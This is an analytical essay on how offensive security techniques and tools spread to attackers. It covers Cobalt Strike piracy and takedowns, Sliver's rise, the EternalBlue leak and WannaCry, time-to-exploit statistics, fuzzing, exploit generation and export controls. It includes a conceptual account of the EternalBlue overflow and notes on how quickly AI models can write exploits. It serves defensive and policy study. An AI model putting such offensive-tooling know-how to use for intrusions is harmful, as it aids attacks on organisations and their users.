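Raphael Mudge, who had also written Armitage, released Cobalt Strike in 2012. He designed it for testers who imitate a patient intruder over several weeks. TechTarget dates the abuse of pirated copies to the same year but gives no case, while Britain's National Crime Agency dates it to the mid-2010s. The first well-documented criminal use is probably a series of bank break-ins in 2016, in which a gang made cash machines pay out to waiting accomplices. Investigators named the gang Cobalt after its tool. Spanish police arrested the suspected leader in March 2018, and Europol announced that the gang had based its malware on Cobalt Strike. Documented criminal use therefore began about four years after the tool's release.

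Several rivals followed. Empire (2015) was free and worked through PowerShell, a scripting tool built into Windows. The security company Bishop Fox released Sliver, also free, in 2019. Brute Ratel is a commercial product similar to Cobalt Strike. It appeared in 2020, and a pirated version leaked on underground forums in 2022, according to *Botnet Threat Update Jul – Dec 2024* (2025) from Spamhaus, which tracks the servers criminals use.

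| Tool | Release | Early documented misuse | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metasploit | October 2003 | Code in the Conficker worm, November 2008 | 5 years |
| Mimikatz | May 2011 | DigiNotar break-in, summer 2011 | A few months |
| Cobalt Strike | 2012 | Cash-machine thefts, 2016 | 4 years |
| Sliver | 2019 | Russian state hackers, reported in May 2021 | 2 years |
| Brute Ratel | 2020 | Pirated copy on criminal forums, 2022 | 2 years |

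The lags for full frameworks get shorter down the table. Better detection must explain some of this, since by 2020 many more investigators were looking for such tools and knew how to recognize them. Criminals had also learned by then what frameworks were useful for, so a new one only had to replace something they already used. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because they include use by state hackers, who are not ordinary attackers, and the leak of a copy, which creates an opportunity for crime but is not itself an attack.

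### How pirated copies spread

Fortra, which has owned Cobalt Strike since 2020, vets its customers and holds them to usage restrictions and export controls. This keeps most criminals from buying the product, but it can't stop them from copying it. Once somebody has "cracked" a copy by removing its licence check, any number of people can duplicate and use it.

Criminals found pirated copies of Cobalt Strike on illegal marketplaces. The National Crime Agency points out that the legal product comes with free training guides and videos, so criminals needed little skill or money to use it.

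Cobalt Strike became part of the ransomware business, in which some groups write the software that encrypts a victim's files and let others carry out the break-ins for a share of the ransom. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) links ransomware associated with cracked copies of Cobalt Strike to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. Attackers also used cracked copies in the attacks on the government of Costa Rica and on Ireland's health service, as did groups acting for Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran in their own operations. Some of these groups could surely have written their own tools, but a tool that thousands of people use is cheap and gives investigators little evidence of who is behind an attack.

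*M-Trends 2026* (2026) has the best long-run data on Cobalt Strike's popularity. Mandiant, the Google company that publishes it, investigates break-ins and records how often it finds Beacon, Cobalt Strike's payload.

| Year | Share of Mandiant's investigations in which Beacon appeared |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 24% |
| 2021 | 28% |
| 2022 | 15% |
| 2023 | 10% |
| 2024 | 5% |
| 2025 | 2% |

At the peak, more than a quarter of the break-ins Mandiant investigated involved a product that its maker was trying to sell only to vetted professionals. Mandiant sees only incidents its customers pay it to investigate, so the share may differ elsewhere, but the trend is clear. Recorded Future, a company that scans the internet for attackers' servers, attributes Cobalt Strike's long dominance to its ease of use, its wide range of functions, criminals' familiarity with it, the difficulty of detecting it, and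 leaked source code that has been available for years.

### Attempts to take the copies down

On 31 March 2023 a federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and an association of healthcare organisations to disrupt servers running cracked copies of Cobalt Strike, Fortra's penetration-testing tool. Their case included copyright claims, since the criminals had altered and misused both companies' code. The order let them notify internet providers and national computer emergency response teams, who helped take the servers offline. Microsoft had brought such cases against particular malware families before, but not against the abuse of a legitimate tool. Microsoft expected the criminals to try again.

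Police action followed in the last week of June 2024, when the National Crime Agency, after two and a half years of preparation, led an operation against 690 instances of the software at 129 internet providers in 27 countries. By the end of the week, 593 were offline.

Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* reports that the number of unauthorised copies in use fell by 80% in the two years to early 2025. Fortra and its partners had seized more than 200 domains. The average time between finding a malicious server and taking it down was less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. Fortra has also changed the product to block the methods that pirates used on older versions.

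Other evidence makes it harder to attribute the whole decline to the campaign. In Mandiant's series, Beacon's share fell by 26 percentage points between 2021 and 2025, and half of that fall came in 2022, before the court order. The takedowns may have contributed to the later decline, but Beacon's share did not drop suddenly in the year they began.

Spamhaus's counts fit the official account even less well. *Botnet Threat Update Jan – Jun 2024* (2024) reports that they fell by 41% in the first half of 2024, but the police operation took place in the last week of that period and can explain very little of the drop. The count rose by 12% in the six months after the operation. The table adds figures for Cobalt Strike and two free frameworks, Sliver and Havoc, from Spamhaus's *Botnet Threat Update Jul – Dec 2025* and *Botnet Threat Update Jan – Jun 2026* (2026).

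| Servers found | Cobalt Strike | Sliver | Havoc | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 3,348 | 665 | 163 | 4,176 |
| July–December 2024 | 3,737 | 495 | 192 | 4,424 |
| January–June 2025 | 4,107 | 1,177 | 458 | 5,742 |
| July–December 2025 | 3,451 | 1,904 | 515 | 5,870 |
| January–June 2026 | 1,110 | 3,008 | 357 | 4,475 |

Fast takedowns could raise Spamhaus's count even as they make criminals' work harder, so a rising count doesn't prove that takedowns failed. A criminal who keeps one server for six months adds one to the total, while one who loses his server every two weeks and replaces it adds 13. Fortra counted copies rather than servers, which may be why its figures look so much better.

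The last column is more discouraging. Cobalt Strike's count fell by two-thirds over the two years, but the total for the three frameworks rose by 7% because Sliver's count more than quadrupled. We would expect this pattern if many users had switched from Cobalt Strike to Sliver, though nobody has followed individual criminals from one tool to the other, and Sliver's growth may include newcomers who never used Cobalt Strike. Sliver is free and open source, so it has no licence check to crack and no vendor who could enforce copyright against unauthorised copies in court.

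Sliver only partly replaced Cobalt Strike, gaining 1,104 servers between the last two periods while Cobalt Strike lost 2,341. The number of criminal control servers of all kinds fell by 30% in the same half year, so part of the drop had nothing to do with frameworks. Cobalt Strike's fall was the largest since Spamhaus began tracking the tool, and Spamhaus leaves open whether the takedowns, a change of tactics or both caused it.

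Detection is another likely cause, and it would explain why the decline began in 2022, which the takedowns can't. Once security products recognise Beacon reliably, attackers have a reason to use something else, even if nobody takes down their servers. Mandiant reports that criminals and spies increasingly misuse programs already on the victim's network, because these attract less attention than malware. ITPro's *Malware-free attacks surged in 2024 as attackers drop malicious software* describes the same shift, using figures from CrowdStrike, another security company.

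In 2025, Recorded Future still found Cobalt Strike on about half of the servers running offensive tools, down from two-thirds in 2024. The share fell partly because Recorded Future was tracking more tools. Metasploit, released 22 years earlier, was second with more than 10%.

### The dispute over publishing

The argument that began with SATAN has continued since, with little data on either side. Those who publish offensive tools say that they train new researchers and let defenders test their own networks. They also argue that serious attackers would build such tools anyway, and that without publication defenders would first encounter them in a real attack. *Offensive Security Tooling is Great, Here is a Defender Telling You Why*, a talk at the HITB conference, concedes in its abstract that criminals abuse the tools but argues that experienced detection teams learn a great deal from studying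 them.

Critics say that free tools save attackers work. Paul Litvak, a researcher at the security company Intezer, summarises their argument in *VB2020* (2020). Each published tool gives adversaries a capability, and defenders lose a chance to force them to spend resources developing it. A determined group could still build its own framework, but if that took six months, the group would have that much less time for attacks, and many groups would never manage it.

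Information Security Buzz (2020) reports that Litvak tried to supply some evidence by collecting data on 129 open-source offensive tools and looking for them in malware samples and security companies' reports. He was especially interested in code libraries that attackers build into larger programs, since published reports rarely mention these. He wrote a program that compiled dozens of such libraries in every likely form and searched Intezer's malware database for matching code. The search found many previously unreported connections between tools and hacking groups.

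This is good evidence that attackers reuse public code and that earlier reports had missed much of this reuse. It can't settle the dispute, because a match doesn't show whether the group would have lost a day without the library or given up.

The best way to test whether attackers would build their own frameworks would be to withdraw a popular one and see what they do. Something close to this happened in 2019, when Empire's developers stopped maintaining it, but the code stayed public and another company soon released an updated version. The campaign against cracked copies of Cobalt Strike is more informative, even though it never removed the tool completely. If attackers readily built their own frameworks, private tools should have filled the gap, but in Spamhaus's counts a free public framework filled much of it. Private tools are harder to recognise and so harder to count, but at least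 the users of the servers Spamhaus counted seem to have preferred a framework that somebody else had built.

That supports the critics' case about ordinary attackers, but stopping publication wouldn't necessarily disarm them. In the first half of 2026, penetration-testing frameworks accounted for 38.6% of the servers linked to Spamhaus's twenty most common malware families. Remote access trojans, which also give an attacker control of a victim's machine, accounted for 46.1%. Some of these trojans are for sale on criminal forums, so a criminal without Sliver could buy one instead, though it would probably be worse.

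The publishers of these frameworks have the stronger argument when it comes to capable groups. Governments had their own hacking tools long before Cobalt Strike, and the state hackers who used cracked copies of it gained convenience and anonymity more than ability.

Mimikatz is the clearest example of a publication that improved defences. A private warning hadn't persuaded Microsoft to change how Windows stored passwords. Delpy released the tool in 2011, and in 2013 Windows 8.1 stopped keeping passwords in readable form by default. Attackers could use the tool throughout those two years, and afterwards against the many organisations that still ran older versions of Windows.

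## How fast a single exploit spreads

Metasploit contains hundreds of exploits, most of which have a much shorter history than the framework. One of the best documented is EternalBlue. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote it and reportedly used it in secret for more than five years. An unidentified group then published it online, and 28 days later attackers were using it to spread ransomware around the world.

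### EternalBlue

EternalBlue exploited a flaw in an old version of SMB, the protocol Windows uses to share files over a network. When Windows converted a list of file attributes from one format to another, it sometimes updated only half of the number that recorded the list's size. It then set aside too little memory for the converted list, which overflowed into other parts of the system's memory. An attacker could trigger this by sending messages to any vulnerable machine that accepted file-sharing connections. Nobody had to open an attachment, so the flaw suited a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next.

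Microsoft patched the flaw that EternalBlue exploits on 14 March 2017, reportedly after a warning from the NSA. On 14 April a group called the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue along with other stolen NSA tools. The leak included the NSA's framework, FuzzBunch, which worked much like Metasploit, so the exploit came already packaged. Before the end of April, internet scans had found tens of thousands of machines carrying a backdoor from the same leak. The security company Proofpoint found that by 2 May, and possibly as early as 24 April, attackers were also using EternalBlue to install Adylkuzz, a program that mines cryptocurrency on other people's computers.

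The WannaCry worm began spreading on 12 May and encrypted files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted roughly a third of England's hospital trusts. NotPetya followed on 27 June. It entered Ukrainian companies through an update to an accounting program, then spread through their networks and into multinational firms. It also stole passwords from memory, as Mimikatz does, so it could reach machines that had the patch.

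| Event | Date in 2017 | Days after the patch | Days after the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's patch | 14 March | 0 | −31 |
| Leak, including the NSA's framework | 14 April | 31 | 0 |
| Adylkuzz (latest possible start) | 2 May | 49 | 18 |
| WannaCry | 12 May | 59 | 28 |
| Metasploit version | Mid-May | About two months | About a month |
| NotPetya | 27 June | 105 | 74 |

Metasploit's version came out a few days after WannaCry, so it was not how the exploit first reached attackers. The US and British governments later blamed WannaCry on North Korea and NotPetya on Russia's military, neither of which is an ordinary attacker. Adylkuzz looks like the work of ordinary criminals, so its 10 to 18 days is the better estimate of how soon they could use the leaked exploit.

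### Why a file travels faster than a method

Cobalt Strike took about four years to reach documented criminal use, and fuzzing took 24 years to become a tool that found deep bugs with little effort. EternalBlue spread much faster because the NSA's specialists had finished the difficult work before the leak, and other people only had to copy a file. Changing the exploit still took skill. Experienced researchers wrote the Metasploit version and needed until June to get the exploit working on an early version of Windows 10.

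Attackers also have reason to hurry, because patching steadily removes their targets. Schneier (2024), in *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days*, quotes a finding by the Five Eyes agencies that attackers have the most success exploiting a vulnerability within two years of its disclosure.

An exploit's price can fall even faster than the number of systems it works on. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (Allodi, 2017) describes a Russian criminal market that Allodi spent about six months getting into. Exploits there cost between $150 and $8,000. When one seller asked $3,000 for an attack on a known Windows flaw, the administrators blocked the sale because they expected the exploit to be public "if not today, tomorrow".

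Sellers in Allodi's records, which run from 2010 to 2017, got faster at offering the exploits they chose. But new exploits arrived more slowly than people often assumed, and the records don't show criminals rushing to adopt every one. A criminal who already has an exploit that works on enough machines doesn't often need a new one.

Whether the patch or the exploit code comes out first also matters. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction v7* compared how quickly several hundred organisations fixed vulnerabilities with how quickly attacks spread from the first organisation to the last. Defenders were ahead most of the time when the patch came first, but they lost much of that advantage when the exploit code did.

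### Secret exploits last for years

An exploit that stays secret hardly spreads at all. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) analysed 207 zero-day exploits from a single private source they call BUSBY. The records covered 2002 to 2016 and included, for many of the exploits, when BUSBY found the flaw, when it had a working exploit and when the flaw became public.

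Once BUSBY had found a flaw, it took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit. The fastest took one day and the slowest 955, but 71% were ready within 31 days. These are calendar days, and BUSBY set some exploits aside for part of that time. The figures also leave out the search for the flaw, which usually takes longer. AI models can now go from a patch to an exploit in hours, though a patch gives them a head start that BUSBY's researchers didn't have.

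The exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years from the discovery of the flaw to its public disclosure. Many were still secret when the study ended, which is the censoring problem from section one. Ablon and Bogart handled it with Kaplan–Meier estimation, which counts each surviving exploit for as long as it was observed, and found a median life of 5.07 years. The average is less certain because they had to assume a mathematical curve for the exploits that outlived the study. A quarter lasted no more than about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years.

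Ablon and Bogart also estimated how often outsiders found and published the same flaws. This happened to about 5.7% of the stockpile in a typical year, under 1% in a 90-day period and about 40% over all 14 years. The yearly rate is lower than one would expect if a quarter of exploits lasted 18 months or less, because the two figures were measured differently. The lifetimes come from 127 exploits with a clear fate, each followed from discovery, when the risk seemed to be highest. The yearly rate is a median across years for a stockpile that also included older exploits and some whose status was uncertain.

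All of this comes from one source, although Ablon and Bogart thought its collection was fairly representative of what a sophisticated government might hold. They could count rediscovery only when somebody made the flaw public. If a second government had found the same flaw and kept quiet, they would still have counted the exploit as secret.

None of the exploit developers interviewed for RAND's March 2017 study believed that leaks had exposed their work. About five weeks later, the Shadow Brokers released EternalBlue, an NSA exploit that had stayed secret for about as long as the median exploit in the study. It became public through theft rather than rediscovery.

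### How soon exploit code becomes public

Few vulnerabilities get a public exploit. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) checked 75,807 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities against two common collections of exploit code. Over six years, only 3,164, about 4%, had a public exploit.

For that 4%, the median time to publication was two days, but the mean was 91 days because a minority of exploits took much longer. Quoting only the median therefore makes the process sound about 45 times faster than quoting only the mean.

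Exploits may also be getting published faster. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) finds that the time between a vulnerability's publication and an exploit appearing on GitHub, the code-sharing site, has shrunk each year. GitHub has been the main place to share exploits since 2018, but it has them for only 2.5% of catalogued vulnerabilities.

The choice of data can matter even more than the choice of average. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, studied vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. Among those whose first public exploit came after disclosure, the median delay was 610 days, about 300 times the CERT study's two days. The two studies cover different sets of vulnerabilities, and Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's records would miss an exploit published earlier on a site they didn't cover. Neither number is a good general estimate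 of how soon exploits appear.

### How an average can be negative

Mandiant's series on "time to exploit" is the most quoted evidence that attackers are speeding up. It tracks the average time between the release of a patch and the first known attack on the flaw it fixes. The first two figures in the table come from SoS-VO's *Time-To-Exploit*, a summary on a security research site. The next two come from Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*, and the last two from its *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

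| Period | Average time to exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 63 days |
| 2020–early 2021 | 44 days |
| 2021–2022 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) |

An attack two weeks before the patch counts as −14 days, so enough early attacks make the average time from patch to exploitation negative. Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws in a year, five of them 20 days before the patch and five 30 days after it. The average is +5 days. The next year they exploit seven flaws 20 days before the patch and three 30 days after it. The average drops to −5 days because a larger share of the flaws are zero-days, although attackers have become no faster.

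A similar effect explains part of the fall to 5 days in 2023. Mandiant studied 138 vulnerabilities from that year, and attackers had used 97 of them, or 70%, before a patch existed. The median was therefore already negative in 2023, so most of these attacks preceded the patch a year before the mean first turned negative in 2024. Attackers also got faster at exploiting flaws after disclosure, so some of the speed-up was real.

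The mean is also sensitive to extreme cases. EternalBlue would count as +49 days if Adylkuzz is treated as the first exploitation, but as less than −1,800 days if the NSA's use is. In a set of 138 vulnerabilities, a single value of −1,800 would lower the average by about 13 days, more than the whole change from 2023 to 2025. Analysts can exclude such outliers, but then the result depends on the cutoff they choose. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy argue against averaging zero-days and later attacks together, and report the two groups separately.

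They also show how hard it is to check Mandiant's series with public data. They found evidence of exploitation for 3,758 vulnerabilities, but only 590 of these also had a dated patch. After they excluded dates from bulk catalogue listings and cases where they couldn't tell whether the patch or the attack came first, 366 were left. The patch came first for 307 of them and the attack for 59, which is close to the reverse of Mandiant's proportions for 2023.

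The main reason is probably that most public "exploitation dates" record when a catalogue listed the vulnerability, which can be years after the first attack. In an earlier run, 40% of the dates turned out to be when someone published exploit code. Mandiant should have better dates from its own investigations, but outsiders can't reproduce its averages from the public record.

### What a falling time to exploit shows

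The fall is bad for defenders even if the exact numbers are uncertain. An organisation that installs every patch on the day of release is still exposed to attacks that began a week earlier. It also needs protections such as limits on how far an intruder can move through its network.

The fall is much weaker evidence that exploit-writing techniques are spreading. Time to exploit depends only on the first known attacker, who may work for a government. In 2025, for example, at least two groups exploited a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, before the patch, and three more did so afterwards. At least one group that used the SharePoint flaws installed ransomware to make money. The delay between the first group and later criminals would measure spread better, but Mandiant's average doesn't include it.

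Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), of Google's threat intelligence group, counted 100 exploited zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, and the annual count has stayed between 60 and 100 for several years. It should have risen if many more people had learned to find and exploit new flaws. The evidence is weak because some attacks go undetected, but the pattern looks more like the work of a fairly stable set of capable groups than the spread of a technique to criminals in general.

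AI is also unlikely to explain much of the fall. The latest figure is for 2025, before language models could reliably write exploits for current browsers. Mandiant attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to ordinary human and organisational failures, and does not consider 2025 the year when breaches became the direct result of AI.

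## What set the speed

The table gives each technique's dates for the four milestones, with the years since its first demonstration in brackets. If a technique hasn't reached a milestone, the number is a minimum as of December 2026.

| Technique | First demonstration | Available to anyone | Commodity tool | Documented use by attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, from the 1988 class project | 1989 | 1989 (0) | 2013 (24) | None (at least 37) |
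| Fuzzing, from the first coverage-guided fuzzers | 2007 | 2007 (0) | 2013 (6) | None (at least 19) |
| Symbolic execution | 2005 | 2009 (4) | None (at least 21) | None (at least 21) |
| Automated exploit generation | 2008 | 2016 (8) | Late 2026 at the earliest (at least 18) | None with the pre-AI systems (at least 18) |
| Penetration-testing frameworks | 2002 | 2002 (0) | 2004 (2) | 2008 (6) |

The first row counts from 1989 because the class project led to a published result that year. Frameworks were fastest whichever start date is used for fuzzing, but the rest of the order is less certain. Fuzzing comes second if counted from 2007 but falls behind exploit generation if counted from 1989. The exploit-generation row also combines two methods, since the solver-based systems never led to a commodity tool and the 2026 date is for a language model.

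At least eight causes could explain these differences, but each one fits only some of the cases well and fails to explain at least one other.

### Missing inputs and machine checks

Symbolic execution is the best example of a technique held back by the technology it depended on. King had a working system by 1975, but constraint solvers and computers were not powerful enough for the method to find flaws in real software until 2005. Exploit generation may have been held back in the same way until language models arrived.

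Good solvers did arrive, but 21 years later symbolic execution still hasn't become a commodity tool. Computing power explains even less of the delay between Bunny, the coverage-guided fuzzer Zalewski released in 2007 and later abandoned, and AFL, his successful one of 2013. If computers doubled in power every two years, a machine in 2013 did eight times the work of one in 2007. Anyone could have made up that difference in 2007 by running Bunny for eight days instead of one. A technique therefore can't work until its missing input arrives, but the arrival is weak evidence of how far the technique will spread.

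Techniques may also have spread faster when a machine could check whether they had worked. Fuzzing is easy to check this way because a fuzzer only has to detect crashes and hangs. According to the University of Wisconsin page on the original project, this simple test let the researchers automate most of the work and compare results across operating systems and vendors. OSS-Fuzz could not have run trillions of tests a week if a person had to judge each output.

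Symbolic execution and exploit generation have an equally good check, because anyone can run the generated input and see what happens, but both spread slowly. Exploit generation spread slowly partly because its check did not distinguish a near miss from a complete failure. Frameworks are harder to explain, because they spread fastest even though no program can determine whether a tester has found the weaknesses that matter most to the client. An easy check helps automate a search, but frameworks became popular without automating much searching.

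### The skill a tool leaves to its user

Bunny and AFL are the closest thing in this history to a controlled experiment, because they differed mainly in how much adjusting they needed. AFL++'s copy of the original design notes lists only three governing principles for AFL, "speed, reliability, and ease of use," and the last two concern how much trouble the user has.

Symbolic execution fits too, since its tools still need expert users, and so do frameworks, which let testers run exploits they couldn't have written.

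The original fuzz program is an awkward case. Anyone could run it by typing one line in 1989, yet almost two decades later InternetNews' *Fuzzing at 18* still described the method as "becoming increasingly popular". Miller himself called it "the stone axes and bear skins version of testing".

The speed seems to depend on how much skill a person needs to get a result that somebody wants. The 1989 program found shallow bugs that few people wanted, whereas AFL found valuable ones without an expert's help. Stated this way, the cause fits all four techniques fairly well, but it is also harder to refute, because one can always say after a tool fails that nobody wanted its results enough.

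### Who keeps the tool working

Many research tools never get as far as Bunny did. Modesti and colleagues surveyed 100 academic hacking tools and found that 41 had no public source code. The other 59 were on GitHub. Nineteen of these had three months or less between their first and last changes, and 17 of the 59 had at most ten changes in total. The researchers suspect that many teams published code mainly to support a paper.

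Twenty of the 59 stayed active for the full three years after release, while 32 stopped within 18 months. So about one in five of the hundred tools surveyed was both public and maintained for three years. This figure is rough, with errors in both directions. Modesti and colleagues wanted only open-source tools but relaxed that rule to reach a hundred, so their sample probably has more public code than academic work in general. Sixteen of the tools dated from 2023, which left little time for them to be abandoned. On the other hand, the researchers left out practitioners' tools, such as those in Kali Linux, a collection popular with testers, so they may have missed some successes. A maintained tool may also still need an expert, so it isn't necessarily a commodity tool.

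The survey suggests several reasons why academic tools are abandoned. Grants end, researchers move to the next paper, and many of them maintain software in their free time. They write documentation more for peer reviewers than for users. Twenty-three of the public tools had no specified licence, and copyright law by default forbids anyone else to copy or adapt unlicensed code.

Publishing a tool's code is evidently far from enough to make it a commodity. Two of the surveyed tools, NAVEX (2018) and FUGIO (2022), generate exploits for websites written in PHP. NAVEX produced 204 exploits and FUGIO produced 68, and both teams published their code. Criminals attack PHP websites all the time, but there is no well-known case of a criminal using either tool.

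AFL is the strongest evidence that maintenance matters. When its original development stopped, volunteers took over the code and kept improving it. KLEE and angr are evidence against this, because both are free and maintained but still require specialists. Criminals pirated Cobalt Strike, which shows that a tool doesn't have to be free to spread.

### Lawful customers and criminal customers

Maintenance costs money, and frameworks had paying customers from the start. Rules can also create demand. The payment-card industry's security standard applies to every organisation that handles card data, and has a guide to penetration testing. The first version of the standard dates from December 2004, after Metasploit's release, so it may help explain why frameworks lasted, but not why they appeared.

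A lawful market helps a technique reach attackers when the buyers, such as penetration testers, want the same functions as attackers. Paying customers don't always speed up the spread, however. ForAllSecure's customers steered Mayhem towards software testing, and Microsoft kept SAGE's code to itself. AFL, meanwhile, spread without anyone having to buy it.

In the criminal market, advanced techniques compete with simpler methods. Smeets (2022), in *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought*, quotes Rob Joyce, then head of the NSA's hacking unit, on how governments get into large networks. Joyce said persistence was enough without zero-days, and many other routes were "easier, less risky, and quite often more productive". If this was true for the NSA, it was surely true for gangs that didn't care which company they robbed.

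Weak targets are plentiful. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a 2025 British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks and only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. At businesses without two-factor authentication, a stolen password may be all an attacker needs. The paper concludes that the cost of skilled labour, rather than a shortage of weak targets, limits the number of attacks.

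Criminals had easier ways to break in, which is probably a large part of the reason why no well-known criminal case involves a fuzzer or a symbolic execution tool, though such use would be hard to detect. They did adopt frameworks, because frameworks made the easier methods, such as stealing passwords and sending phishing emails, more profitable. A stolen password usually opens only one account or machine, and a framework helps with everything after that.

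### Moving defences

A technique can also spread slowly because its targets keep changing. Exploit generation is the clearest case. Windows had non-executable memory from 2004 and address randomisation from 2007, so this research was already behind when it began in 2008. The AEG system of 2011 still worked only on programs without these defences, so criminals had little use for it.

Frameworks also faced changing defences, but they still spread quickly. Vendors patched the flaws behind Metasploit's exploits, so contributors added new ones. Security products began to detect Cobalt Strike, and some attackers apparently moved to Sliver. People kept updating the frameworks, usually because it was part of their job. Academics had no comparable reason to keep updating their exploit generators.

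The problem largely didn't affect fuzzing, because users run the fuzzer on their own copy of a program and can switch off any protection that gets in the way.

### Export controls and other laws

Governments have tried to slow the spread of hacking tools, mainly through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states (41 at the time) that agree on which weapons and dual-use goods should need an export licence. Its decisions aren't binding, and each member implements them through its own laws.

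*Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) describes how hacking tools came under the Wassenaar export controls. During the Arab Spring, it became clear that repressive governments were using Western surveillance software against dissidents. In 2013, Britain and France persuaded the Wassenaar members to add "intrusion software" to the control list. To meet the definition, software had to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and also extract data or make a program run instructions from outside.

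The group controlled the systems used to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. It aimed to cover the suites that companies sell to police and intelligence agencies. But an automated exploit generator also fits the description of a system that "generates" intrusion software, and almost any penetration-testing framework could be a system that "communicates with" it.

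The proposed American version, set out in the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), was broader still. It would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada, expressly included penetration-testing products, and counted proprietary research on vulnerabilities as controlled technology. Officials would normally have refused a licence for anything with zero-day capabilities or a rootkit, which hides an intruder's presence. The Register's *Infosec controls relaxed a little after latest Wassenaar meeting* (2017) reported that, under one reading of the controls, even Metasploit would have needed an export licence.

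The proposal drew 264 comments. Security companies and independent researchers warned that it would obstruct finding and reporting flaws, since a researcher might need a licence to send an exploit to a foreign vendor. The Commerce Department withdrew it. American negotiators failed to get narrower wording from the other members in December 2016 but succeeded a year later. The new text narrowed the language about operating or communicating with intrusion software to "command and control". It also exempted technology shared to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack.

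The United States adopted the controls in October 2021, almost eight years after agreeing to them. The rule in the Federal Register (2021) includes an exception allowing exports to most destinations without a licence. International Trade Insights (2022) reports that the government then postponed the rule's start date from 19 January to 7 March 2022.

The final rule could have changed little of this history, because most of the tools spread through open publication and the rule restricts only some sales of private tools. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency responsible for the rule, says in its *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) that publicly available software is outside the regulations altogether, and that the new controls don't cover exploits themselves. Metasploit and Sliver are both free for anyone to download.

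The timing also rules out much influence from the 2013 agreement. Metasploit was a commodity tool nine years earlier, and AFL came out in the month before the meeting that adopted the agreement. Shellphish published its exploit generator in 2016, when the United States had no such rule in force. Criminal law has been no more effective at stopping publication. The Budapest Convention of 2001, an international treaty on cybercrime, covers the misuse of hacking tools, but Metasploit appeared two years later. Prosecutors can still charge people who break into networks with such tools, and the fear of prison presumably deters some of them.

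Cobalt Strike is the strongest example in favor of legal limits, because export checks and copyright law both made it harder for criminals to use. But many attackers seem to have switched to Sliver, which anyone may lawfully copy.

The Wassenaar controls were meant to stop companies from selling surveillance systems to repressive governments. The dates of free security tools can't show whether they did that, so it would be unfair to call the controls a failure on this evidence.

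### Whether a tool is enough

Even a free, easy tool may not give its user much power. Smeets, a political scientist at ETH Zurich, observed that more than 40 states had publicly set up military cyber commands, but few were known to carry out operations. He lists five things a command needs: people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and an organisation. He puts people first, and includes linguists, lawyers and analysts as well as hackers.

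Infrastructure includes the servers and internet addresses used to run an attack and the places where a team can rehearse it. A Russian group spent more than $95,000 on infrastructure alone for its operations against people involved in the 2016 US election. Before Stuxnet, the attack that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, the United States and Israel reportedly built a copy of the Iranian plant to test the code. Smeets argues in *No Shortcuts* that the barriers to such operations are still too high for many states, and that a state can give another only limited help by transferring its capabilities.

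Schneier comes close to the opposite view in his July 2026 essay, though he doesn't mention Smeets. He distinguishes skill, what a person knows how to do, from ability, what that person can get done. The two were nearly the same for most of history, but computers separated them, because one skilled person can write a program that gives the same ability to thousands of people who know very little. Schneier expects AI to widen the gap.

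He also worries about who these people are. Doctors and engineers could do great harm with what they know, but their long training usually teaches them professional ethics too. Somebody who gets the ability from a tool skips that training. The worry is reasonable, although training is an unreliable filter in computer security, where some government hackers also work for criminal gangs.

Smeets and Schneier disagree less than it seems, because they have different attacks in mind. In the Hear This Idea interview *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, Smeets compares hacking to stealing a handbag from a car. Anyone with a hammer can smash the window of a car parked on a dark street, but taking the bag from one specific car while it is moving at two in the afternoon requires a team and a plan. He thinks one hacking course is enough for the first kind of cyberattack. States usually want the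 second kind, and most criminals are happy with the first. This may also be why estimates of what an attack costs vary so much. Lohn mentions a comparison in which they differed by a factor of a million.

WannaCry gives some support to each of them. Smeets considers exploits perhaps the least important of his five elements, but he agrees that WannaCry and NotPetya would probably have done much less damage without the leaked American tools. The leak gave North Korea's hackers an ability they hadn't built themselves. The worm spread, but it earned very little in ransoms, which Smeets blames partly on poor development.

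The more successful ransomware gangs needed skilled staff even after good tools became easy to get. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a study of internal records from Conti, one of the largest gangs, which advertised jobs requiring considerable knowledge and training. Conti used Cobalt Strike, so it wasn't short of packaged tools. A single attack with a borrowed tool is enough to reach the fourth milestone, and Schneier's distinction matters most for that milestone. How much harm follows depends much more on the factors Smeets lists.

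### A ranking, and how much to trust it

The causes differ in how much of the record they explain. In order of importance for the arrival of a commodity tool, they are probably:

1. **The skill needed to get a result that somebody wants.** It is the only cause with a comparison as close as Bunny and AFL behind it.
2. **Missing inputs.** They account for the longest single delay, the three decades between King's system and DART, but they stop mattering once they arrive.
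3. **People with a reason to maintain the tool.** This combines free implementations with the lawful market, because the market often pays for the maintenance.
4. **A machine check for success.** Fuzzing depended on it, and frameworks mostly did without it.
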